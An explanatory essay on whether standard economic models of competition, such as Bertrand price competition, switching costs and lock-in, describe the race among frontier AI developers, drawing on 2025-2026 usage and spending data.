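# Do ordinary models of competition fit the race for frontier AI capability?

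## The question and the economic terms it needs

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They sell access to those models and to products that run on them, such as chatbots and coding tools, while racing one another to build more capable models. As of late 2026, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI in the United States, with Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek some months behind.

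Economists have models for most forms of rivalry between firms, including price competition between sellers of near-identical goods, competition for customers who find switching inconvenient, and races for the same patent. It is an open question which of these models, if any, describes frontier AI. The answer bears on how fast developers go and what any one of them would lose by slowing down.

### Why falling behind might cost more in AI

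In an ordinary market, when a rival releases a better model, customers move some of their work to it and the developer's revenue dips. But the developer keeps its staff, chips and cash, so it can train another model, and if that one is good enough the customers come back. Something like this has happened repeatedly. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (April 2026) describes the lead passing from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic in roughly half a year. The swings can be much shorter. In mid-September Ara Kharazian, an economist at the finance company Ramp, found Ramp's customers spending more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since December. According to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, Anthropic was narrowly back in front by the end of that week. Ramp's customers lean toward fast-growing technology companies, which probably switch more readily than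 most. Still, a developer in this position loses sales roughly in proportion to the time it spends behind.

If the prize is a capability that keeps its owner ahead, falling behind once could be final. The usual candidate is an AI system that can design and train its own successor, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The first developer to have such a system could speed up its research while its rivals still worked at the pace of their human staff. By the time a follower matched the leader's old model, the leader's advantage would have grown, and the follower's next release would not recover any of the lost ground. Rivals who expected this would have reason to spend far more than current sales justify, and to refuse a pause that an ordinary company could accept.

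Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the last step "closing the loop". Anthropic says it has not reached this step and that reaching it is not inevitable. Its engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that measures what people produce with AI help, which is some way short of a system that runs the research itself.

Some evidence suggests that developers see the stakes this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, went through the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. He concluded that closing the loop is the core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. A prospectus is hard to use as evidence, because companies fill it with everything that could conceivably go wrong. Risks take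 up nearly a third of this one, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They include risks from the loop itself, such as flaws passing from one model to the next and new models arriving too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them.

The argument holds even if no lead would last, as long as the people in charge believe one would. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that executives who think winning settles the fate of humanity will set their research budgets accordingly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues similarly that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners on safety.

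A lead can be valuable even if it doesn't guarantee winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers competing for a commercial prize, where arriving earlier improves a developer's odds. If all three arrive together, each has a one-in-three chance. If one arrives a year before the others, its chance rises to 55 percent and each follower's falls to about 22 percent, a loss of about 11 percentage points. For a prize worth $1 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration, that loss is worth about $110 billion. This is more than three times the $33.2 billion that *Anthropic Has No Moat* (Lasn, 2026) gives as Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. If the prize is large enough, then, a follower can lose more than a year of sales even in a contest that is far from winner-take-all. Gan set the strength of this effect so that the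 developers in the model would choose to put half of their computing power into research, and did not estimate it from market data.

Gan also notes that customers can switch to a later model, so arriving first might be far from decisive. The more easily customers can switch, the less an early arrival is worth, unless something other than customers sustains the lead. Self-improving AI would do that, which is why the strong form of the argument relies on it so heavily.

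### The product market and the capability contest

The two rivalries need separate names. The *product market* is the sale of access to models and of products that run on them. The *capability contest* is the rivalry to reach a given level of AI capability first, whether or not the developer then sells it.

Companies can lead in usage while trailing in capability. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them, lag closed models by about four months on average. Yet in August 2026 they processed more than half of the text on Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to many companies' models, up from 13 percent in April. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* gives these figures and reports that Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending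 on the platform.

In practice, the rivalry for customers and the rivalry for capability affect each other. Revenue pays for research, and new capability brings in revenue. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its prospectus came from models less than six months old. Developers also use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and study safety. Gan's baseline scenario assumes that 45 percent of computing power goes to customers, 50 percent to training and 5 percent to safety. Success with customers can therefore leave less computing power for research. In the spring of 2026, demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was so strong that the company had frequent outages and too little computing power.

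### Two meanings of "business software"

The term "business software" covers two very different things. This makes it less useful as a comparison for AI, though people who expect AI to settle into a normal industry often use it that way.

It can mean access to a model through an application programming interface (API), where a customer's program sends text to the developer's servers and receives the model's answer. To change supplier, the customer points the program at a different address and checks that the answers are still good enough. Lasn, a software developer, estimates that this takes an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, think routing tools have removed most of that work, and they expect model access on its own to become a commodity.

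It can also mean established enterprise software, such as the SAP, Salesforce or Workday systems in which a large firm keeps its accounts, customer records and payroll. Leaving one of these systems is notoriously hard. Narayanan and Kapur repeat a description of the process as "open-heart surgery", and they give high switching costs as one reason such software has earned gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supply. *The Headless Firm* (2026) also treats high switching costs as typical of these older markets.

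The argument that AI is like business software, and that a developer which falls behind will therefore recover, can apply only to API access. It does not hold for enterprise software, where a supplier whose product slips may keep most of its customers for years because switching is so difficult. If they do leave, the same difficulty makes them hard to win back, however good the supplier's next release is. Falling behind therefore does less harm at first than it would with API access, but possibly much more later.

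Both meanings fit some part of the AI business today. Narayanan and Kapur find the models largely interchangeable but products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code less so, and they describe developers working hard to sell more of these products. Surveys can overstate how dependent customers already are. When the automation company Zapier polled 500 US executives in 2026, 47 percent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day, but a sudden shutoff is a harsher test than a planned move. Something close to such a shutoff happened that summer, when Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models and could comply in time only by turning them off for everyone. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software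 company Avantra, recalls that teams which had planned for the loss of a supplier barely noticed, while the rest scrambled. The cost of leaving a supplier therefore depends partly on how the customer prepared.

The comparison is weak on the cost of supply, whichever meaning one picks. One more copy of an ordinary program costs its maker almost nothing. But an AI agent uses computing power every time it works, so each additional customer adds real expense, as *The Headless Firm* points out.

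### The terms

A *switching cost* is what a customer gives up, in money, time, data or habit, by changing supplier. Someone who changes banks, for example, has to move every standing payment and learn a new app. For AI users, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists accumulated chat history, the set-up of agent tools and links to other software as switching costs, but does not treat them as insurmountable. *Lock-in* occurs when a customer stays with a supplier because switching costs exceed the gain from a better or cheaper rival. Lasn gives the example of an iPhone owner who passes over a cheaper Android phone with a better camera because leaving would mean giving up photos, messages and apps.

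*Multihoming* means using several suppliers of the same service at once, as people do when they keep two taxi apps on their phone. It is common in AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 large companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that 81 percent of them used three or more families of models, up from 68 percent less than a year before. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) compares this rise with the share of teams that changed provider in a year, which was only 11 percent. A customer with three suppliers can shift most of its spending from one to another without leaving any of them, so the 11 percent, which looks like lock-in when taken alone, understates how freely customers move their spending.

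A product has a *network effect* when it becomes more useful to each user as others join. Shops accept Visa because many shoppers carry it, which gives more shoppers a reason to carry it. AI models have only weak network effects so far. Narayanan and Kapur judge that OpenAI's GPT store, an attempt to create a marketplace around ChatGPT, was unsuccessful.

*Economies of scale* exist when the average cost of a product falls as its maker supplies more of it. A film costs the same to shoot whether a thousand people watch it or ten million, and training a model is similar. *Marginal cost* is the cost of supplying one more unit. When an airline has an empty seat, the marginal cost of another passenger is a meal and a little fuel. A model developer's unit is a token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. The marginal cost of a token is mostly the cost of computing power.

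*Winner-take-most* describes an outcome in which the leader gets by far the largest share of the value and the others divide the rest. Web search is a familiar example. Mint's *Cracks are appearing in OpenAI's dominant façade* includes Google's hold on search in a series of such victories that began with Microsoft's Windows. The article, from November 2025, is about how quickly rivals were catching up with OpenAI, which had until then been the company to beat.

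### What decides which model fits

Four things determine which economic model suits a given part of the competition.

1. How easily customers move. If moving is cheap, sellers of similar models have to compete on price. If it is expensive, each developer has some power over the customers it already holds, and the hardest fighting is over new ones.

2. How many firms the costs allow. *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of the market for large AI models, finds fierce competition among the leading companies, alongside economies of scale that may concentrate the market later. Narayanan and Kapur count at least three companies that have managed to stay at the frontier.

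3. Whether a lead grows or fades. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) sets out the two opposing views. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the gap closes. In the other, feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower cannot restore the balance, the situation that gives the study its title.

4. How the prize is divided. In Gan's model a single number governs this. At zero the prize is a lottery and speed earns nothing. As the number rises, the first developer to arrive comes close to certain victory. In between, a head start improves a developer's odds and leaves its rivals a reason to keep going.

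## Price competition between similar models, and how often customers switch

The simplest model of a market with easy switching is *Bertrand competition*, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. It is named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883. In this model, two sellers are enough to push the price down to marginal cost, which leaves neither of them anything toward the cost of developing the product. If access to AI models works this way, a developer whose rivals catch up loses its profit even if it keeps its customers.

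### The Bertrand result with two sellers

Suppose developers A and B sell access to models that customers cannot tell apart. Serving a million tokens costs each developer $2. Customers want 100 million tokens a day in total, will pay up to $10 per million, and buy from whoever is cheaper. If both developers charge $10, each sells 50 million tokens a day at a margin of $8 per million and makes $400.

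Now A cuts its price to $9.90. All of B's customers switch to A, which makes $7.90 on each of 100 units of a million tokens each, or $790. B makes nothing, so the next day it charges $9.80 and takes every customer. A cut slightly reduces the seller's margin on each token but doubles its sales. With price *p*, marginal cost *c* and a cut of size *e*, undercutting raises profit when 2(*p* − *c* − *e*) > *p* − *c*, which means the margin, *p* − *c*, must be more than twice the cut.

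If a one-cent price cut is enough to move every customer, the two developers keep undercutting each other until their margin is about two cents and both charge roughly $2. Neither can then raise its price without losing every customer, or lower it further without losing money on every token. A developer that had spent $100,000 on training its model would have recovered the money in 250 days at $10, but would never recover it at $2.

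The same formula shows how customers' reluctance to switch protects a seller's margin. If customers will switch only for a discount of $4, because they prefer their current supplier's model or find switching a nuisance, then *e* is $4 and the seller keeps the full $8 margin. Lower costs also help a seller. If B's cost were $3, A could charge just under $3, serve everybody and keep almost $1 per million tokens. A could also earn a margin by having a better model. If customers valued A's model at $4 more than B's, A could charge nearly $6 while B sold at cost, but A would lose that margin as soon as B caught up. Bertrand competition therefore gives developers a strong reason to stay ahead even when there is no lasting prize.

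### The case for treating model access as a commodity

Narayanan and Kapur think model access fits Bertrand's conditions unusually well. They accept that the theory describes a single round of pricing with no switching costs, and that firms in most industries easily avoid the outcome it predicts. But they argue that sellers of model access have fewer ways to avoid it than most firms do.

Their main reason is that the models are so similar. Customers can see this from hundreds of public benchmarks, or standard tests, on which the top models score close together. Apple makes its products hard to compare by advertising ease of use instead of processor speeds. Many customers don't need a frontier model, and an open-weight model is good enough for them.

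Costs are also similar, in their view. Research ideas spread quickly between developers, so each pays about as much as the others to train a model of a given quality, and the cost of serving it varies even less. Developers can serve customers almost anywhere, so location doesn't protect them from competition as it could protect the only railway in a town. Railways and utilities sometimes colluded to keep prices high, but AI developers could hardly do this with slightly weaker models competing fiercely for the same work. Routing tools also keep switching costs low.

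Narayanan and Kapur find support in the history of six capital-heavy industries. In the late 1990s, telecom companies expanded fiber capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep only 2 to 4 percent of revenue as net profit. Cloud computing companies did better by making it hard for customers to switch, and chip manufacturing did better because TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips. However, Mihir Kshirsagar, their colleague at Princeton, blames regulation for the thin returns in railways, electricity and telecoms. If he is right, those cases are weaker evidence of what competition alone will do to AI.

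Narayanan and Kapur calculated how much developers would have to sell to make up for thin margins. They start from estimates that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and assume that the industry has five years to recover it. That requires $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion of profit a year. At a net margin of 5 percent, annual revenue would have to reach $16 trillion to $32 trillion. The upper figure is about a quarter of world GDP.

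The revenue needed depends heavily on the margin. At 25 percent, the same investment would require $3.2 trillion to $6.4 trillion a year. The calculation may also overstate this revenue, because companies normally work out net profit after depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its life. A company with a 5 percent net margin after that charge has already covered that year's share of the cost of its data centers. The calculation makes a good case that higher volume could not make up for margins as low as those of airlines, but it assumes the 5 percent margin and is no evidence that margins will fall that far.

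Narayanan and Kapur don't think price competition has fully squeezed developers yet. They expect that to happen once expensive training runs stop producing much better models and developers no longer have to keep upgrading. They also expect developers to escape the squeeze by selling products instead of just access to models.

### Scarce computing power

Bertrand's argument assumes that a developer that cuts its price can serve all the customers this attracts. Suppose instead that A and B each have chips for only 50 million tokens a day, and that both already sell all they can produce at $10. If A cuts its price to $9.90, it sells no more tokens, and its daily profit falls from $400 to $395. Neither developer gains by undercutting the other, so the price stays at $10 even though the models are identical.

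According to Narayanan and Kapur, the research firm SemiAnalysis expects scarce computing power to keep developers' gross margins high. Narayanan and Kapur reply that the shortage is temporary, because companies are building more data centers and finding ways to get more tokens from each chip. Even during the shortage, if chips are the scarce input, chipmakers can raise their prices until developers have little margin left. The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo, whom Narayanan and Kapur also discuss, expect hardware suppliers to take a large part of AI's value for this reason.

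Prices in 2026 loosely fit the idea of a shortage that eased. In the spring, when Anthropic was struggling to meet demand, OpenAI charged up to 92 percent more for GPT-5.5 than for its predecessor, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also cost more to use than the model it replaced. By the autumn prices were falling. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that the average price Ramp's customers paid for a million tokens fell 21 percent in a month. That average can fall because developers cut their prices or because customers move to cheaper models. The drop is also weak evidence about margins, because developers would have kept the same percentage margin if the cost of serving a token had also fallen 21 percent.

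### Differences that benchmarks miss

Models with similar test scores may differ in ways that customers care about. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied this in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), using data from two marketplaces. One is OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single account and processed more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. Its customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and nearly half of recent usage was programming. The other is Microsoft's Azure cloud, which provided daily records for individual firms from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure's customers are probably more established, but nearly all the models they used came from OpenAI.

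Demirer and colleagues put open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens below 30 percent, even though these models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same benchmark score. If benchmark scores were all that mattered besides price, open-weight models should have taken almost the whole market. Their share climbed to 45 percent in August 2025 but fell back to 25 percent in December. It has since grown, but mainly in tokens. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), who had access to OpenRouter's account-level records, found in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that open-weight models had 48 percent of the tokens in April 2026 but only 15 percent of the spending, which means customers paid about five times as much per token for closed models.

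Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. The benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or customers may value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries and poorer support. The blogger whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, favors the second kind of explanation and adds reliability and content policy to the list. He concludes that brand matters more than intelligence, because benchmark scores alone explain only about 10 percent of the variation in prices, while adding the developer's identity to several other features explains another 13 percentage points. These figures don't establish that, since the amount a factor seems to explain depends on which others are already in the calculation, and most developers release either only open models or only closed ones. But he is right that customers pay for something the benchmarks leave out.

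Open-weight models also allow a more direct test of Bertrand's result. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to one, and more than 20 companies host some of the most popular. The product is nearly identical across hosts, but prices for the same model vary widely instead of settling at the single low price that the theory predicts. In the most extreme cases, the standard deviation of the hosts' prices is 1.7 times their average. Faster hosts charge more, which explains some of the spread, and a few hosts may run slightly cut-down versions.

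Closed models also depart from the theory in that their developers seldom change prices, though Narayanan and Kapur stress that developers can do so freely. Weighted by usage, only 0.9 percent of closed-model prices change in a given week, compared with 10.5 percent of open-model prices. The developer of a closed model usually keeps it at its launch price and later releases a better model at about the same price, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet.

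Competition on quality can hurt a developer as much as competition on price. In about two years, the price of a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of a thousand. If a developer kept its list price but stopped releasing better models, rivals would soon offer the same quality for a tiny fraction of that price.

### How customers respond to prices and new models

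The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. In Bertrand's model, an individual seller's elasticity is effectively infinite, because the smallest price cut brings in every customer. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that hosted the same open-weight model as their prices changed from day to day, and estimated an elasticity of 1.11. A host that cut its price by 10 percent sold about 11 percent more tokens, so its revenue hardly changed.

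Taken at face value, an elasticity of 1.11 means that a host would make the most profit by charging about ten times its marginal cost. Companies selling identical models are unlikely to keep prices that high for long. More likely, the estimate is low because few customers check prices every day, and a lasting price difference would lead many more of them to switch. Some of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which picks the host for many requests partly by price.

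Other researchers have found even weaker responses to price on the same platform. Borri and colleagues repeated the analysis with account-level records and, in their strictest comparison, found no statistically significant effect of price on usage. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, compared different models and found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. That comparison is weak evidence about price competition, because better models tend to cost more and customers choose them for their quality.

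New models have a more visible effect on usage. On OpenRouter, Anthropic had half of all tokens at its peak in early 2025, Google had just over 40 percent by the middle of the year, and xAI gained rapidly on both from late August. None of the ten most popular models of December 2025 existed in February. They accounted for about 30 percent of usage in September and about 60 percent in December.

Despite such figures, Demirer and colleagues found little sign of customers rushing from one developer to another when they examined individual launches. They tracked usage of the leading models for 20 days before and after each release. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose. Usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Azure's records show a similar pattern for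 the launch of GPT-4o in 2024. Customers quickly dropped older models, almost certainly OpenAI's own, since Azure's customers used little else at the time.

xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 is a useful case because it gained so much so quickly. Helped by subsidies and deals that made it free in some coding apps, it won a huge share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week. Yet usage of the other leading models carried on along its earlier trend. Google and Anthropic lost *share* because the total grew, without any visible loss of existing usage.

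MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* suggests three possible reasons why so few users switch developers. Testing a new model may cost more than it seems, users may have built their applications around a particular model, or the models may really be different. The first two are switching costs, which would protect a developer for a while after it falls behind. But if customers stay only because they prefer its model, they can leave as soon as they like another one more.

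Launches were also not controlled experiments, and 20 days is little time to rebuild an application. A rival may take work that would otherwise have gone to an older model, which in a growing market would appear as slower growth. Even over longer periods, the rankings change far more among models than among developers. Borri and colleagues ranked both by spending in the first months of 2026 and found that after 12 weeks, only 35 percent of the top ten models were still in the top ten, compared with 80 percent of the top ten developers.

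Spending has also become more concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of the companies' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,000 for five equal companies. For developers' shares of spending on OpenRouter, this index rose from about 2,000 in January 2024 to about 3,400 in April 2026, roughly the level of three equal companies. Borri and colleagues found that concentration fell when measured by tokens instead. Customers used cheap models from a wider range of developers, but most of their money went to a few expensive models.

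### Firms that use several models

Multihoming, or using more than one model, is the most common evidence that switching is easy, but it is hard to interpret. On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025. Most of these firms still put more than 90 percent of their usage on a single model, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that they were mostly experimenting with the others.

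This finding supports both sides. A firm with a second model already connected has done some of the work of switching, and can threaten to move if its main supplier raises prices or falls behind. But it has had the chance to move and has mostly stayed with its main supplier. Its concentrated usage doesn't show whether it is locked in, because in Bertrand's model too, every customer buys everything from one seller until another becomes cheaper. A company with one main task and no switching costs might well run 100 percent of its work on whichever model does that task best. The only way to tell whether a company is locked in is to see what it does when a better offer comes along.

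Azure's figures have another weakness as evidence about suppliers, because nearly all the models in use were OpenAI's. A firm that ran hard tasks on GPT-4o and easy ones on an older OpenAI model would count as using several models, even though it depended entirely on OpenAI.

Surveys give much higher numbers. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 323 business leaders in May 2025. Among those whose organizations used generative AI, 80 percent reported using tools built on more than one underlying model, and 38 percent reported four or more. By comparison, 47 percent of those who answered a question about cloud computing used more than one cloud provider. The researchers interpret the use of several models as a deliberate effort to avoid lock-in. *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, a summary of the research from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, mentions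 the simpler possibility that people use different models because each is better at certain tasks.

The survey probably overstates how common multihoming is. Invitations went to the mailing list of a Harvard institute for digital business, and only 0.5 percent of recipients took part, so the respondents are probably unusually interested in AI. They also answered for whole organizations, so an organization would count as multihoming if one team used only ChatGPT and another used only Claude. The researchers disclose that Farronato later joined an advisory council at Anthropic and that the other three have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases.

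Much of the disagreement between these sources comes from what they count.

| Source | Who is counted | What counts as several | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asoni and colleagues, May 2025 | Organizations using generative AI | Tools built on different models | 80% |
| Demirer and colleagues, mid-2025 | Firms on Azure | Models used in one month, mostly OpenAI's | About 50% |
| Borri and colleagues, 2024–2026 | Accounts on OpenRouter | Providers used at any time | 70% |
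| Borri and colleagues, April 2026 | Applications on OpenRouter | Models used in one month | 36% |

The last two rows come from the same platform. An account holder may try many providers over two years, but a finished application usually runs on one model at a time. The applications probably matter more to a developer worried about losing revenue, because they keep sending requests long after the experiments have ended.

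### What US businesses pay for

Ramp's payment data cover more than 70,000 US organizations, including many that never use a marketplace like OpenRouter. Each month Ramp publishes the share of its customers that pay each AI supplier. Anthropic's share rose from about 9 percent to 34.4 percent in the year to April 2026, passing OpenAI's 32.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. Kharazian said at the time that he had never seen a software industry where newcomers could upset the leaders so quickly.

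OpenAI's share hardly changed over the year of Anthropic's rise. If Anthropic took its new customers from OpenAI, OpenAI must have replaced nearly all of them. The index gives only totals, so it cannot show whether this happened. The same 32 firms in every 100 might have paid OpenAI throughout, or 15 of them might have left while 15 others joined.

By July Anthropic had almost 44 percent and OpenAI about 40. Part of the increase may come from a change in Ramp's method, since both companies' figures jumped by about seven points between April and May. Over the summer OpenAI began to grow faster than Anthropic. Kharazian linked this to new products that software developers liked, and to the high cost and data-storage rules of Anthropic's Fable model. Kitson (2026) concludes in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that companies regularly switch suppliers as new models come out.

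The number of paying firms does little to support that conclusion. In October Anthropic had 44.8 percent and OpenAI 40.6, both slightly above their July levels. OpenAI's recovery is much clearer in spending, where it briefly overtook Anthropic in September. Customers seem to have kept paying the same suppliers but shifted spending between them.

Many firms pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, 56.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid for AI, while the two companies' shares add up to 85.4 percent. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both, which is half of all the firms that paid for AI. At least 70 percent of OpenAI's customers were also paying Anthropic. The share paying a third supplier, SpaceXAI, rose from about 4 percent in September to 6.3 percent in October, and Kharazian expects the company to put more pressure on prices. He also says it has an immense advantage in computing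 power. If that makes its tokens cheaper to produce, it weakens Narayanan and Kapur's assumption that developers have similar costs.

Counting firms can give a misleading picture of revenue because spending is so uneven. In Ramp's data, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. In a group of 1,000 firms, that would be ten firms, and losing a typical one of them would cost the two developers as much as losing about 400 of the other 990.

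The biggest spenders are also much alike. Most are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm among them spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with about $16 for the median firm in the whole sample. Paying engineers to test every new model and move work to the best one is worthwhile for a firm spending $10,200 per employee, but hardly matters for one spending $16. A developer that fell behind could therefore lose a large part of its revenue within months while the number of firms paying it barely changed. Ramp's data omit many large corporations that use other expense systems, and these may switch more slowly.

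### Telling switching apart from growth

In a growing market, a supplier can lose share without losing customers. Suppose 30 firms pay OpenAI and 10 others pay Anthropic, so OpenAI has 75 percent of the market. The next year, 40 more firms start buying AI, and 30 of them choose Anthropic. If no customers leave, each supplier now has 40, and OpenAI's share has fallen to 50 percent. The market among Ramp's customers has been growing, with the share paying for AI rising from just over 50 percent in March 2026 to nearly 56 percent in July.

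A developer that falls behind in such a market loses new customers first. This could still be very expensive, especially if those customers become hard to win over later. But the loss is slower than in the Bertrand model, where all customers leave at once.

OpenRouter's data have a different problem, because its users chose a tool made for switching. They pay a 5.5 percent fee when they buy credit, which makes little sense for a company that plans to use one supplier for years and could buy from it directly. OpenRouter's customers therefore probably switch more readily than most. This makes it more striking that few of them change developers after new releases, since businesses with direct contracts are likely to switch even less. The data can also mislead when a company tries Claude on OpenRouter and then signs a contract with Anthropic, because it disappears from the platform and looks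 like a customer that Anthropic has lost.

Figures on how long users stay come closer to measuring switching. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the people who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a far higher share than among people who started later. They argue that customers tend to stay with the first model that solves their problem. However, they tracked each model separately, so someone who upgraded to Anthropic's next model counts as having left. Some DeepSeek users left and came back, apparently after trying the alternatives.

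Borri and colleagues avoid the upgrade problem by following accounts across all of a provider's models. Of the accounts that tried one of Anthropic's models for the first time, 12.8 percent were still active in the twelfth week, compared with 6.4 percent for Meta. Most of these users were probably just experimenting. The figures don't show where the departing users went or how much they had been spending.

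A direct measure of switching would track the same customers' monthly spending with each of their suppliers. Researchers could then divide each change in a developer's revenue into money from firms new to AI, changes in existing customers' overall use of AI, and money that moved to or from a rival. Ramp already sees its customers' payments to different suppliers, so it could publish much of this. Contract dates would also help, because when a firm has committed its spending for a year, researchers can't observe its willingness to switch until the year ends.

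Even with such records, researchers would need to know why customers moved. A good test would change the price or availability of one model for reasons unrelated to its quality. A developer could offer discounts to randomly chosen customers and measure how much of their extra usage came from rivals. Researchers could also study outages, or the shutdown of Anthropic's top models in the summer of 2026. If the affected firms shifted their work within days and returned when the models did, their switching costs were low in both directions. If they stayed with the new supplier, they could manage the first switch but didn't think it was worth switching back. Firms that stopped work until the models returned were the most dependent. Because a few firms provide most of the revenue, the biggest spenders' behavior would matter far more than the average customer's.

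## How lock-in forms and what it does to competition

Customers' reluctance to switch protects a seller's margin, but it doesn't necessarily make developers rich or let them fall behind safely. In the standard theory of switching costs, which the economist Paul Klemperer developed in the 1980s and later surveyed with Joseph Farrell, locked-in customers are valuable, so sellers give up much of that value competing to win them in the first place.

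### A two-year example

Suppose two developers, A and B, sell equally good AI services that cost each of them $100 a year to supply. A customer will need the service for two years. Changing supplier after the first year would cost the customer $30 in staff time and rebuilt software.

The second year is easier to work out first. If the customer started with A, B can offer to serve it at cost, for $100, but switching adds $30, so the customer would pay $130 in total. A can therefore charge up to $130 and make $30. If the customer started with B, B could do the same.

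Both developers know in the first year that whoever wins the customer will make $30 in the second, so each is willing to lose up to $30 to win. Competition therefore pushes the first-year price down to $70, below the $100 cost of supply at which it would stop in Bertrand competition. The winner loses $30 in the first year and earns it back in the second, so it makes no profit overall. The customer pays $70 and then $130, the same $200 total as if switching were free. With any cost *c* and switching cost *s*, and ignoring interest, the first price is *c* − *s* and the second is *c* + *s*, so a higher switching cost increases the early discount and the later markup by the same amount.

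Developers therefore compete mostly before the customer has chosen. A developer whose model is poor when the customer chooses misses both years' sales, even if it catches up a few months later.

Lock-in does raise profits if some sellers cannot afford the early losses. If B has no money to lose, it cannot charge less than $100. A then wins the customer at $99.99 and keeps the whole $30 in the second year. Rich companies therefore gain the most from switching costs.

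Profits can also rise when a seller has to charge old and new customers the same price. Suppose in the second year A has 80 locked-in customers paying $130, on whom it makes $2,400, and 20 new customers enter the market. To win them, A must lower its price for all 100. At a price of *p* it would make 100(*p* − 100), which is more than $2,400 only if *p* is above $124. B can therefore charge the new customers up to $124 before A gains by competing for them. If nobody were locked in, the price would be $100.

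Published token prices work somewhat like this, since a developer that cuts them also gives the discount to its existing customers. Anthropic has still cut its prices. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, reports that lower prices reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A developer whose customers could not switch would have had less reason to give up that much revenue.

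The price of a given quality of AI output falls so quickly that a customer can overpay in the second year even if their price doesn't rise. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate from the investment research company Morningstar that a customer still paying the late 2024 price two years later would be paying 34 times the going rate.

Narayanan and Kapur suggest that developers could instead make money from locked-in customers by charging for results, such as a fee for each customer complaint an agent resolves. They don't expect this soon, because developers have no good way to measure results inside a customer's business. A fee per complaint would also tempt customers to combine several problems into one complaint, and tempt suppliers to close complaints without solving them.

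### When a better model breaks lock-in

A customer switches from provider A to provider B when B's combined advantage in quality and price is greater than the switching cost, *s*. If *v* is what a service is worth to the customer and *p* is its price, this happens when (*v*<sub>B</sub> − *v*<sub>A</sub>) + (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) > *s*.

Suppose a customer of A faces a $30 switching cost, and B releases a model worth $50 a year more to the customer than A's. At equal prices the customer leaves, and A would have to charge $20 less than B to keep it. If B's model is worth only $10 more, the customer stays, and A can charge up to $20 more than B. The same switching cost has no visible effect while each generation of models is much better than the last, but starts to hold customers once the improvements get smaller. Easy switching today is therefore weak evidence that switching will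 stay easy if progress slows.

How long a rival's lead lasts also affects whether customers switch. A customer that expects its own supplier to catch up will compare the switching cost with what it would gain from the rival's product in the meantime.

| Value of B's lead to the customer | Time needed to recover a $30 switching cost | If A will catch up in four months |
|---|---|---|
| $20 a month | 1.5 months | The customer leaves and gains $50 |
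| $5 a month | 6 months | The customer stays |
| $2 a month | 15 months | The customer stays |

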